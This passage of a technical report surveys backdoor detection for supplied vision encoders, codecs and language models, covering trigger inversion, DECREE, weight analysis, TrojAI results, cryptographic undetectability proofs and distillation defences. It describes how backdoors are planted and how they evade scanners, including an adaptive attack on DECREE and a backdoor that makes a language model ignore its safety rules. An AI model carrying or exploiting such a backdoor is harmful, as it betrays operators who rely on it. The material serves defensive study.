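The loss is small when the classifier answers t. The term ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the area of the trigger, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. The result is a small pattern that turns nearly any picture into category t. Repeating the search for every category gives a list of sizes, and the method then checks whether one of them is suspiciously small:

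anomaly index of t = (median size − size for t) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between a size and the median. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. An index above 2 counts as evidence of a backdoor.

Suppose a classifier has ten categories, and the search finds patterns of size 12, 70, 74, 78, 80, 84, 86, 90, 94 and 98. The median is 82 and the MAD is 8, so the smallest pattern has an index of 70/11.9, or about 5.9. The method flags the classifier and gives the defender an approximate trigger to examine.

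The rule does not work for the factory's classifier because it has only two categories. The median of two sizes is halfway between them, so the smaller one always has an index of 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however tiny it is. An engineer would have to compare the sizes with those from a similar system that the factory trusts.

Feature extractors, by contrast, have no categories to search through, but a defender could attach a classifier and scan the two together. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, training three classifiers on the features of an encoder compromised by BadEncoder's method. The attacker's target was a picture of the digit one.

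| Classifier's task | Category for the digit one? | Anomaly index | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Yes | 2.18 | Yes |
| Everyday objects | No | 1.23 | No |
| Traffic signs | No | 1.49 | No |

Neural Cleanse found the fault only where the classifier had a category that matched the attacker's target. It missed two other classifiers, as did another scanner, ABS. To rely on either scanner, a defender would have to guess the target and obtain labelled pictures for a task that includes it. Even that may not be enough, since Neural Cleanse also missed a compromised encoder in a timing test on house numbers. An operator who uses CLIP with written descriptions has no trained classifier to scan.

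### DECREE, a scanner for encoders

Feng and colleagues built DECREE, the first backdoor scanner for encoders that needs neither a classifier nor labels. It looks for a trigger that makes an encoder produce nearly the same features for different pictures. Among 1,024 random pictures, adding the trigger raised the average cosine similarity of the features from 0.22 to 0.29 on a clean encoder, but from 0.24 to 0.99 on a backdoored one. A defender can search for a pattern with this effect without knowing which features the attacker chose.

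1. Collect about 1,000 unlabelled pictures, and start with a random mask m and pattern Δ.
2. Apply them to a batch of N = 128 pictures with the same formula that Neural Cleanse uses, and run the altered pictures through the encoder g.
3. Average the cosine similarity of the features over all pairs in the batch.
4. Adjust the mask and pattern to make the mask as small as possible while keeping that average above 0.99:

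   minimise ‖m‖₁ subject to (1/N²) Σ cos( g(x′ᵢ), g(x′ⱼ) ) > 0.99

5. Divide the size of the final mask by the largest size that any input to the encoder could have. If the result is below 0.1, flag the encoder.

For a 32 by 32 pixel colour picture, the largest possible pattern size is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. In one experiment, the real trigger was a white square covering about 10% of the picture, and DECREE recovered a pattern of size 114, for a score of 114 / 3,072 = 0.037. The recovered pattern can be smaller than the real trigger because the encoder learns to respond to only part of it. On clean encoders, the search produced patterns scattered over most of the picture.

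The test set contained 444 encoders, 111 clean and 333 backdoored, ranging from small networks trained on CIFAR-10 to versions of CLIP. DECREE detected 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones, an accuracy of 98.9%. All three misses were CLIP encoders whose target was a set of written descriptions instead of a picture. Feng and colleagues explain that with several descriptions, the triggered features gather around several points, so they cluster less tightly.

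DECREE needs little data. Its score hardly changed when the researchers used 50 pictures instead of 1,000, and it still separated clean from backdoored encoders when the pictures came from a different collection than the encoder's training data. Scanning a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds, whereas Neural Cleanse required more than an hour to train a classifier before its scan could begin. However, the defender needs the encoder's parameters, so a supplier who sells access to an encoder without releasing it can prevent the scan.

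The accuracy figure applies to strong backdoors with a simple trigger. For attacks with a target picture, Feng and colleagues used a white square in the corner as the trigger and kept only encoders whose backdoor worked at least 99% of the time. In a smaller trial, green and purple squares gave average scores of 0.082 and 0.081, close to the threshold.

Feng and colleagues also tested DECREE against an attacker who knows about it and trains the encoder to keep the triggered features apart. A moderate effort raised the score to 0.084, which DECREE still flagged. A stronger effort raised it to 0.14 and escaped detection, but the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 69.9%. They count this as robustness, but a 70% success rate might be enough for an attacker who wants to get a compromised component past inspection.

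Later work has weakened the case for DECREE. The 2023 paper already reported two attacks that it missed: CTRL, which spreads its trigger over the whole picture, and SSLBackdoor, which succeeded less than 10% of the time. Feng and colleagues also adapted two attacks with whole-picture triggers from classifiers to encoders, found that they worked only about 10% of the time, and concluded that triggers without distinct features could hardly succeed against encoders. That conclusion no longer holds, because Liu and Zhang's 2025 attack uses an imperceptible trigger that works almost every time. The DRUPE attack makes triggered features blend in with ordinary ones, which weakens the separate cluster that DECREE relies on. In their 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues judge that many classical reverse-engineering tools work against reusable patches but struggle with triggers that differ from picture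 to picture and with backdoors inherited from pretrained encoders.

Newer defences for encoders, such as DeDe, DEFUSE and BackdoorIDS, check individual pictures. They cannot establish that an encoder is clean before use unless the defender already has a picture containing the trigger, so DECREE is still useful for inspecting an encoder when the defender has no such picture.

DECREE is poorly suited to codecs because its search relies on triggered outputs all becoming alike. In Yu and colleagues' attack on street scenes, each rebuilt picture still resembles its own original, and only the segmentation network's labels change. The factory could instead run Neural Cleanse's search through the whole pipeline f(g(·)), looking for one small pattern that makes the pipeline label pictures of faulty parts "sound". That might find a sticker, but it might well miss Yu and colleagues' triggers, which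 a program computes separately for each picture. It would also miss faults like those Ji and colleagues planted, which affect one chosen photograph and need no added pattern.

### Looking for traces in the parameters

Weight analysis examines a component's parameters without running it. Planting a backdoor changes the parameters, which may leave statistical traces. Reese and colleagues describe one team that computed summary statistics for each layer, such as the average, spread, extremes and singular values (which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions). The team then trained an ordinary classifier on these statistics to tell clean models from backdoored ones.

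A simpler version uses the parameters themselves. It lines up all the numbers in a model as one long vector θ and estimates

Pr(backdoor) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·θ + b))

where w and b come from training on example models of both kinds.

This comparison requires each position in θ to mean the same thing in every model. Positions often don't match, because the units in a layer can swap places without changing what the network does. Sorting each layer's numbers by size removes the dependence on order but loses their positions. On small digit classifiers that started from different random values, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.87. On one type of network for street scenes, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. Most of the street-scene models began as copies of public pretrained networks, so their positions probably matched already and sorting only discarded information.

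Weight analysis works best when the defender has good reference models. If a supplier adapted a component from a public model, the defender can subtract the original parameters from the component's and study what the supplier changed. Analysis is also easier on small networks, because a backdoor requires larger changes that stand out more. In a large network, many tiny changes can add up to a strong backdoor. Detection is hardest when a large network has an easy task, because much of its capacity is spare.

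Reference models for encoders take a long time to produce. Feng and colleagues make this point about MNTD, a scanner that learns from example models and judges them by their outputs rather than their parameters. MNTD needs 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models, and making one backdoored encoder by self-supervised learning can take 48 hours. At that rate, making the backdoored models one after another would take about 11 years.

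A check by a team at the University of California, San Diego, needs far fewer examples. In a classifier with a backdoor that works on any picture, the target category has to cover a much wider range of features than the others. The final layer's weights for that category therefore tend to have an unusually large sum, which a standard outlier test can detect. The check can't be used on an encoder supplied without a classifier, because the encoder has no such layer.

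The factory has only one codec, of a private design, and no collection of similar codecs, clean or compromised, so weight analysis is of little use to it unless the supplier started from a public model. Weight analysis also produces only a probability, whereas trigger inversion gives an engineer a pattern to show the supplier, who can try it and see the codec fail.

### Tests on models the developers had never seen

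Researchers usually test their scanners on backdoors they planted themselves, and can adjust the threshold until the results look good. TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, did not allow this. It began in 2020 and focused on organisations that acquire a finished model and cannot see how it was trained. Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026.

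In each detection round, the competing teams developed their scanners on a set of labelled models. They then sent each scanner as self-contained software to NIST, which ran it, without a network connection or human help, on a second set that the teams never saw. A third set showed whether teams had tuned their scanners to the second one through repeated submissions. In all, the test teams built 19,264 models, ranging from tiny malware classifiers to language models with nine billion parameters, and about half of the models had backdoors. In later rounds, teams received fewer models for development, in some cases one clean model and one backdoored one.

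The table gives the best AUC the report lists for each approach in six rounds. These AUCs compare whole models rather than individual images.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
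| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | Not listed | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. These figures only partly support this. Trigger inversion was clearly better in the second object-detection round, where the models came from several designs and datasets, but weight analysis did equally well in the first, which used two designs and one dataset. The report's category of trigger inversion is also broad, and includes a method for game-playing agents that measures how sensitive the agent's choices are to its observations without ever reconstructing a trigger.

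The test team ran scanners from three successive image-classification rounds on the models from all three rounds. Several scanners that did well in their own round did poorly in the others, although the task was the same. One team's December 2020 scanners, for example, succeeded on that round's models but not on those from August 2020 or February 2021. Another team's scanners, however, generalised better with each round.

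Some scanners had memorised their examples. In the February 2021 round, three consecutive submissions from one team scored very well on the released models and badly on the hidden ones, until a later version corrected the problem. The test team found no sign that anyone had tuned a scanner to the hidden test set, which suggests that keeping it hidden worked.

Moving to a different kind of model took far more effort. Object detectors report many boxes per picture, and a backdoor might affect any of them. Scanners for image classifiers, including Neural Cleanse and ABS, would have averaged 50 hours per model, but the August 2022 round allowed ten minutes. A team led from Purdue University designed ODSCAN, a scanner that takes a few hundred seconds. Reese and colleagues conclude that techniques that work for images often fail for language, and that each new domain required significant work.

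An operator who downloads a scanner therefore can't count on its published accuracy for a component of a new design. None of TrojAI's 27 collections of models consisted of encoders or codecs on their own, so even its hidden tests provide little direct evidence of how well a scanner would work on the factory's codec.

### Natural trojans and false alarms

Trigger inversion sometimes finds a small, effective trigger in a model that nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. They arise when a model learns a shortcut from its training data, for instance by associating cows with the grass that usually surrounds them. An attacker who discovers the shortcut can exploit it much like a planted backdoor.

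Natural trojans caused many false alarms in TrojAI, particularly in the August 2020 round, whose models had not been trained to resist adversarial examples. Ex-Ray, another method from the Purdue team, tries to separate the two kinds. Suppose Neural Cleanse has found a pattern that turns pictures of Alex into pictures of Brian, as far as the classifier can tell. The method then proceeds as follows:

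1. Find the smallest group of internal units that distinguishes the two men. Swapping the values of these units between a picture of Alex and one of Brian must swap the classifier's answers.
2. Find the corresponding group for pictures of Alex with and without the pattern.
3. Compare the groups. If they largely overlap, the pattern imitates a real difference between the men, such as the shape of the nose, and the trigger is natural. If they do not, the pattern probably belongs to a planted backdoor.

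Adding this check raised the overall accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of ABS by 17% to 41%.

The factory would have the same problem. An uncompromised classifier should label any sound gear "faulty" if a picture of a crack is pasted onto it. A search for small patterns that work on every gear would therefore find the crack, even though it is the defect that the classifier is supposed to recognise. A pattern that makes the classifier label cracked gears "sound" would be more suspicious, unless it merely covers the crack.

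Finding a natural trojan doesn't justify accusing the supplier, but the codec is still easy to fool, so the factory may want it repaired. Reese and colleagues also report that some of the programme's methods can help find and fix ordinary safety flaws.

The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how common planted backdoors are. Reese and colleagues report that tests using TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories have found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. If one encoder in a thousand were compromised, DECREE's error rates would produce about 18 false alarms for every real one. A positive result would then be a reason to test the recovered pattern and question the supplier, but it would be far from proof of tampering.

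### Language models and the problem of removal

Four teams reached a perfect AUC of 1.00 on language models in the April 2024 round, but the hidden test set held only 12 models. If six of them had backdoors, random scores would rank all six above the clean models about once in 924 attempts. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain these results, but 12 models cannot represent the variety of backdoors an attacker might plant.

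BAIT, the Purdue team's method, succeeded by searching for the attacker's output instead of searching through all possible triggers. The backdoored models had learned to produce a fixed sentence, and in such a model each word of the sentence strongly predicts the next, even after an ordinary prompt. BAIT tries every entry in the model's vocabulary as a first word and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the words that follow. The method depends on the attacker wanting the model to produce a particular text. Other researchers have built a backdoor that makes a model ignore its safety rules whenever the conversation turns to computer science, and a backdoor of that kind need not produce any fixed sentence.

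Weaker backdoors, which may be enough for an attacker who can try a trigger many times, were also harder to find. The test team assembled 12 further language models in which every trigger worked less than 95% of the time, and ran the four perfect scanners on them. The scanners' results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, the same kind of change had reduced the scanners' AUC only slightly, by a median of less than 0.05.

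Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a security crisis. They argue that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. The scores from April 2024 are compatible with this argument, because the models in that round used fixed sentences as both triggers and outputs.

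If a scanner finds a backdoor, repair methods can weaken it, but removing it completely without harming normal performance remains an unsolved problem, and nobody can be certain that a repaired model is clean. A factory with a choice of suppliers would do better to reject a suspect codec than to repair it.

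## Mathematical limits on detecting a backdoor

The scanners described so far all miss some backdoors. Since 2022, cryptographers and learning theorists have proved that in some settings no practical detector can succeed, and that in others a defender can nearly always succeed. The outcome depends mainly on what the defender can see and what they have to decide.

### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. A dishonest company could pass the bank's accuracy check and still build in a secret way of getting any loan approved. It could then use a secret key to work out which details an applicant should change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and sell the applicant that advice.

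Let h be the model that an honest supplier's training procedure returns, and h̃ the model that a dishonest supplier returns instead. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm A can tell which of the two it has received:

|Pr[A answers "honest" for h] − Pr[A answers "honest" for h̃]| ≤ negl(n)

The security parameter n is a number that the supplier can raise to make detection harder. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A quantity is negligible, written negl(n), if it eventually falls below 1/nᵏ for every positive k. An efficient detector can beat guessing by only a negligible amount when a backdoor is undetectable.

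Goldwasser and colleagues define three forms, which differ in what the detector can see:

- **Black-box undetectability** concerns detectors with black-box access.
- **White-box undetectability** concerns detectors with white-box access. It is the strongest form, because anyone who has the parameters can also run the model.
- **Statistic-access undetectability** concerns detectors that see only averages. An acceptance test that reports a single accuracy figure is a detector of this kind.

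### Why test queries cannot settle the matter

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, a dishonest supplier can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor whatever training procedure the customer requests. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most modern cryptography depends on them.

The proof establishes a stronger property than the definition requires. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find a single input on which h̃ and h give different answers, even with access to the parameters of h̃.

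Suppose an engineer tests a component for weeks, choosing each input based on all the earlier outputs. Until one of those inputs happens to be a trigger, an honest component and a compromised one produce exactly the same record of inputs and outputs, so any verdict based on that record must be the same for both. This is true even though the engineer knows every input. A trusted copy of the honest component would not help, because the two would agree on everything the engineer tried.

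Under the earlier bound for rare triggers, about 300,000 random tests would probably hit a trigger that affects one input in 100,000. Random testing is impractical against a cryptographic trigger. At a common security level, a guess activates the trigger with a probability of about 1 in 2¹²⁸, so a tester who made a billion guesses a second for a century would have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of success.

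The theorem applies to testers who have to produce the trigger themselves, but once the system is in use, the attacker supplies it. If the factory keeps its original pictures, comparing the classifier's answers on x and z can still expose the fault when a triggered picture arrives. Collecting triggered pictures would not let the factory predict the next one, however. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their black-box backdoor is non-replicable, which means that seeing many triggered inputs does not usefully help an observer make new ones.

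The result also means that querying a supplied classifier cannot certify that it is robust. Even if somebody invented a training method whose classifiers had no adversarial examples, a dishonest supplier could deliver a classifier that passed every efficient black-box test just as a robust one would, although a slight change to any input could make it err.

Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide this backdoor from someone who reads the model, and they acknowledge that such a reader may recognise it. An operator therefore has good reason to insist on seeing the parameters, since testing alone cannot rule out a backdoor in a component that the supplier offers only as an online service.

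### When the parameters are open to inspection

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove white-box results, but only for two kinds of small network. Both have a single hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. The proof for one kind assumes that certain lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid, are hard. Much post-quantum cryptography is also based on these problems. The proof for the other kind assumes that sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is hard. This is the task of telling pure noise from noise that varies slightly more along one hidden direction involving only a few coordinates.

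For these networks, a detector can do hardly better than guessing, even with every weight, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The dishonest supplier runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Proof that the supplier followed the agreed training procedure is therefore not enough unless it also shows where the random numbers came from.

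Unlike the black-box backdoor, the backdoors in these networks are not protected against copying, so anyone who has compared one triggered input with its original can trigger others. Whether they would survive if the random layer were also trained, as it is in most networks, is an open question. Goldwasser and colleagues write that under standard cryptographic assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Their theorems support this for testers who can only submit queries, but only for the two small kinds of network when testers can read the parameters.

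In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) prove that a supplier can plant a white-box undetectable and non-replicable backdoor in a deep network trained by any method, provided the supplier then obfuscates it. Obfuscating a network means rewriting it so that it behaves almost the same but is very hard to understand. In their setting, an honest supplier also obfuscates its networks, as a company might to protect trade secrets or private training data. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a way of rewriting programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart two rewritten programs whose originals had the same size and behaviour.

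The proof compares a compromised network with an honest one, both obfuscated. If codecs are normally delivered unobfuscated, an obfuscated one would attract attention before anyone scanned it. A contract could also forbid obfuscation. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too inefficient for practical networks.

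*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves a white-box undetectability result for pretrained image classifiers, assuming that sparse PCA is hard. However, the clean models used for comparison come from a specially built reference distribution rather than from ordinary training.

### A random projection with a hidden weakness

All of these white-box results concern efficient detectors, which leaves open whether a detector with unlimited computing power could succeed. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a limit that applies even to such a detector. They study a preprocessing step called a random projection, which shortens a list of n numbers to m numbers by multiplying it by a table of random values:

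g(x) = Ax, where A has m rows and n columns

The values in A are independent draws from a bell curve. Nobody trains this component, but it roughly preserves the distances between inputs, so it is useful for shrinking data before a classifier processes it.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a dishonest supplier can produce a table that is statistically close to an honest one and still gives the supplier a secret advantage. They measure closeness by the total variation distance, which also limited what a monitor could learn from z alone, but here it compares complete sets of parameters instead of outputs. When the distance is small, even a detector with access to every parameter and unlimited running time can do little better than guess. Up to logarithmic factors, the distance is at most on the order of √(m/n), so it shrinks as the projection compresses more strongly. Training further layers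 on top cannot increase the distance, because the training procedure is the same for both tables.

The misbehaviour that the proof covers is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example: two clearly different inputs receive nearly the same output. Let F be the whole network. For any input x, the supplier can find another input x′ such that

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ δ

for a very small δ. Nobody without the secret can efficiently find any pair of inputs that is nearly as close, if lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Bogdanov and colleagues define the backdoor's strength as the smallest output distance that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest distance that the supplier's pairs produce. A strength above 1 means that the secret gives real power.

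The theorem for deep networks requires three things of their design:

- The first layer is a random projection that training leaves unchanged.
- The remaining layers, r, neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. For any two outputs u and v of the projection, α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖r(u) − r(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖, where α and β are fixed positive numbers. Mathematicians call such a function bi-Lipschitz.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

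With these constraints, the strength is at least of the order of

(α/β) · 2^(n/m) / √(nm)

apart from minor factors. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that fixed random layers are an established technique, that some designers limit stretching to make networks more robust, and that digital data are discrete anyway. But most classifiers break the bi-Lipschitz constraint. Reducing hundreds of features to ten category scores gives some very different inputs the same scores, so an outsider might find close pairs too. The proof that only the supplier can find them then fails, although the parameters are still just as close to honest ones.

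To show that a network can learn something useful within these constraints, Bogdanov and colleagues trained one on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. A fixed projection reduced each picture's 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and further layers turned these into an embedding. A simple classifier that used the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Accuracy fell to 86.5% when they narrowed the range of grey tones so that altered pictures would keep valid pixel values. In their illustration, the embeddings of an ankle boot and its altered copy were much closer than those of two different ankle boots.

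This network is too small for the theorem to guarantee much. With n = 784 and m = 256, 2^(n/m) is about 8 and √(nm) is 448, so the formula gives a strength far below 1 unless the constants it leaves out are large. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the total variation distance at this size to future work, but a test they describe gives an idea of it. Square all the values in the table and add them up. For an honest table the sum averages mn, with a standard deviation of √(2mn). For a compromised one, the average is lower by about m, which amounts to

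m / √(2mn) = √(m/2n) standard deviations

In the clothing experiment, this quantity is about 0.4, so a detector can be right roughly 58% of the time. If a projection reduced a million pixels to a thousand numbers, the same detector would be right about 50.4% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no other test can do much better as the sizes grow.

In a separate trial, Bogdanov and colleagues used projections from 100 numbers to between 10 and 30. Using the secret, they found pairs of inputs whose outputs were less than a billionth apart, while the best of three search algorithms got no closer than 0.03. A backdoor this strong is far beyond what the theorem covers, and they acknowledge that such a table is no longer statistically close to an honest one. They consider it plausible that no efficient test could tell the difference, but have not proved it. They also report that people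 without the key to the lattice-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

Such collisions could matter in a system that compares embeddings to decide whether two pictures match. They matter less in the factory, because the theorem does not give the supplier a way to choose what the second input shows. An altered picture of a cracked gear would have nearly the same features as the original, and the label "faulty" would still be correct. An operator worried about a random projection can also generate their own random numbers and train the later layers on top.

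### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a monitor that judges one input at a time and can read the whole model. They describe the contest as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of ordinary inputs and an honest function h from a known class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
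3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a tampered function h* from the same class. It must disagree with h on x*, but may disagree on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. A coin toss determines whether the defender receives h with a fresh random input or h* with x*. The defender has to say which pair it is.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that gives the right verdict with probability at least 1 − δ, even against an attacker who knows the strategy.

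Suppose every function in a class takes one of a million serial numbers as input and returns yes for exactly one of them. The attacker fixes an honest function that returns yes for 7, and the trigger is then drawn at random and turns out to be 512,033. The only function in the class that changes the answer for 512,033 is the one that returns yes for it. To insert a backdoor, the attacker must therefore give the defender a function that returns yes for the input the defender is judging. The honest function would do this for only one in a million random inputs, so the defender should raise an alarm whenever the answer is yes.

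The order of the moves is essential. If the attacker saw the trigger before choosing the honest function, they could choose one that returns yes for 512,033 and a tampered one that returns yes for some other random number. In both cases the defender would receive a function with a random special number and an unrelated input for which it returns no, so the defender could not tell the cases apart.

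The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. The serial-number functions have a VC dimension of 1, because some return yes for a given number and others return no, but none returns yes for two numbers. If the class contained a function for every possible list of answers to a million inputs, its VC dimension would be a million, and an attacker could change one answer without changing any of the others.

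Christiano and colleagues prove that for a defender with unlimited computing power, the VC dimension d nearly determines the outcome. As d grows, the highest confidence that any strategy can guarantee is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(dε) )

where Θ(dε) means a quantity proportional to dε, up to constant factors. Defence works when tampering affects a share of inputs much smaller than 1/d. The strategy is to learn a fresh function from the suspect one:

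1. Draw about 1/(5ε) ordinary inputs and record the suspect function's answers. A sample of this size contains an altered answer at most about a fifth of the time.
2. From these examples alone, predict the answer for the input under suspicion.
3. Repeat with new samples many times and take a majority vote.
4. Raise an alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function's own answer.

The proof limits the chance of a wrong verdict to about 15dε when there are enough votes, where d is the VC dimension. With d = 10 and ε = 1 in 100,000, that is 0.15%. For neural networks, d is usually at least comparable to the number of parameters. With a million parameters and the same ε, the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the chance of a wrong verdict.

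This strategy also takes exponential time in general, because the prediction step requires a very large search. Christiano and colleagues prove that every class that can be learned efficiently from random examples is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the learning algorithm instead. However, a class can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. Their example, which they acknowledge is contrived, is a class of random functions so different from one another that the attacker has no suitable h* to choose.

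Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than any learning algorithm. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf that contains the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, each further question halves the share of inputs that reach a given leaf. The defender only has to count the questions and raise an alarm if there are too many.

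Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, tampering may affect at most one input in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion), and the alarm goes off when an input takes 20 or more questions. In an honest tree, a random input reaches a leaf that deep with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. Let the trigger reach a leaf after k questions in the honest tree and k* in the tampered one. Every input that gives the same answers as the trigger to all these questions also gets different results from the two trees, and at least 1 in 2^(k + k*) inputs do so. The limit on tampering therefore means that k + k* must be at least 40. Since k is almost always below 20, k* is almost always above 20, and the alarm goes off.

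Efficient defence against backdoors fails for classes of functions rich enough that their workings can be hidden. Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient strategy does appreciably better than guessing for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can express practically any efficient computation. In the proof, the tampered circuit differs from the clean one on a single input. A defender with unlimited time would nearly always detect the backdoor, so the evidence is present but takes too much computation to extract.

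### Why the theorems do not contradict one another

The table sets out what each theorem assumes the detector can see and what it has to decide.

| Result | What the detector receives | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Answers to its own queries | Does this model have a backdoor? | Efficient detectors fail if one-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Every parameter of a small random-feature network | Does this model have a backdoor? | Efficient detectors fail if lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
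| Kalavasis and colleagues | Every parameter of an obfuscated network | Does this model have a backdoor? | Efficient detectors fail if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Every parameter of a network with a fixed random first layer | Does this model have a backdoor? | All detectors have an advantage of at most about √(m/n) |
| Christiano and colleagues, learnable classes | The model and one input | Is this input the trigger? | An efficient defender wins if the trigger is random and ε is small enough |
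| Christiano and colleagues, general circuits | The model and one input | Is this input the trigger? | Efficient defenders fail if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

A scanner that checks a whole model may have to search an astronomical number of inputs to find the trigger. A runtime monitor only has to recognise the trigger when the attacker uses it, so it could detect a backdoor that a century of queries would not uncover. If the model is obfuscated, both finding and recognising the trigger can be infeasible.

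The random trigger matters as much as the timing. The game fits fairly well with the fault that Ji and colleagues planted, because that fault affects one patient's ordinary photograph and the attacker chooses the patient for a reason unrelated to the model. It fits less well when the attacker adds a sticker or computes a special alteration. The freshly learned function in the voting strategy is reliable on average for ordinary inputs but may be wrong on inputs unlike those it learned from.

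The impossibility result of Pichler and colleagues has a different cause. Their detector lacks information about the data or the attack, and more computing power would not provide it.

### How far the proofs apply to components in use

The black-box theorem is closest to ordinary practice because it allows any training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for models with a single output, but the argument about identical query records does not depend on the type of output, so an operator has no reason to expect a codec to be exempt. The backdoor is harder to use in the factory than at the bank, however. An applicant can enter exact digits on a form, but a camera photographing a marked part would not reproduce exact pixel values. The attacker would probably need to alter the digital picture before it reached the codec, although Goldwasser and colleagues say a modified backdoor could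 tolerate limited noise.

None of the theorems covers the most common case for an operator who can read the parameters, which is an ordinary, unobfuscated deep codec whose layers were all trained. They don't prove that a supplier could hide a backdoor in such a codec, or that an inspector would find one. DECREE and the scanners in TrojAI found many backdoors in ordinary networks, but nobody had designed those backdoors to be provably undetectable. The scanners' success is evidence about known kinds of attack, and doesn't rule out that a supplier could use cryptography to hide a backdoor.

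The proofs that defence is possible also do not cover real components. A codec is far more complex than a small decision tree, and natural pictures are not spread evenly over all possible inputs. Christiano and colleagues hope for more methods like the one for trees, which examines how the model reached its answer without running it on other inputs. However, they describe a logical formula that defeats an obvious version of this approach, which is to look for unusual activity inside the model. The tampered formula gives a wrong answer on only one input, yet every combination of signals at each of its internal gates is common in ordinary use. They also leave open whether circuits with few layers can be defended efficiently, which would be an important step towards defending neural networks.

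Christiano and colleagues point out that even in the game with obfuscated circuits, a defender who had the secret key used to build the tampered circuit could easily recognise the trigger. They therefore suggest studying games in which the defender learns more about how the model was made.

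## Reducing the harm without finding the backdoor

An operator who cannot tell whether a component has a backdoor can apply a defence to every component. The TrojAI researchers concluded that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely without harming normal performance, so the realistic aim is to weaken it until the attacker can't rely on it. Most components are presumably uncompromised, and the defence reduces their accuracy without any benefit. That loss of accuracy therefore matters as much as the defence's effect on a compromised component.

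### Copying an encoder into a fresh one

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. If the student learns only from clean pictures, it never sees how the teacher responds to a trigger. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, tested this on feature extractors. Their defender has the suspect encoder and 5% of its training pictures, known to be clean, but doesn't know the trigger or the target. The version they recommend works as follows:

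1. Fine-tune the suspect encoder, which means training it a little further on the clean pictures. The result is the teacher.
2. Create a student of the same design with random parameters, and train it on the same pictures as a warm-up.
3. Run clean pictures through both networks. At each layer, compute an attention map, which records how strongly the layer responds to each part of the picture.
4. Adjust the student's parameters until its maps resemble the teacher's. The teacher doesn't change.
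5. Discard the suspect encoder and train the classifier on the student's features.

The table gives the results for encoders compromised by BadEncoder's method.

| Operator's task | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 82.27%, 75.36% | 98.64%, 5.06% |
| House numbers | 69.32%, 63.92% | 99.14%, 28.53% |
| Everyday objects | 76.18%, 67.16% | 99.73%, 12.23% |

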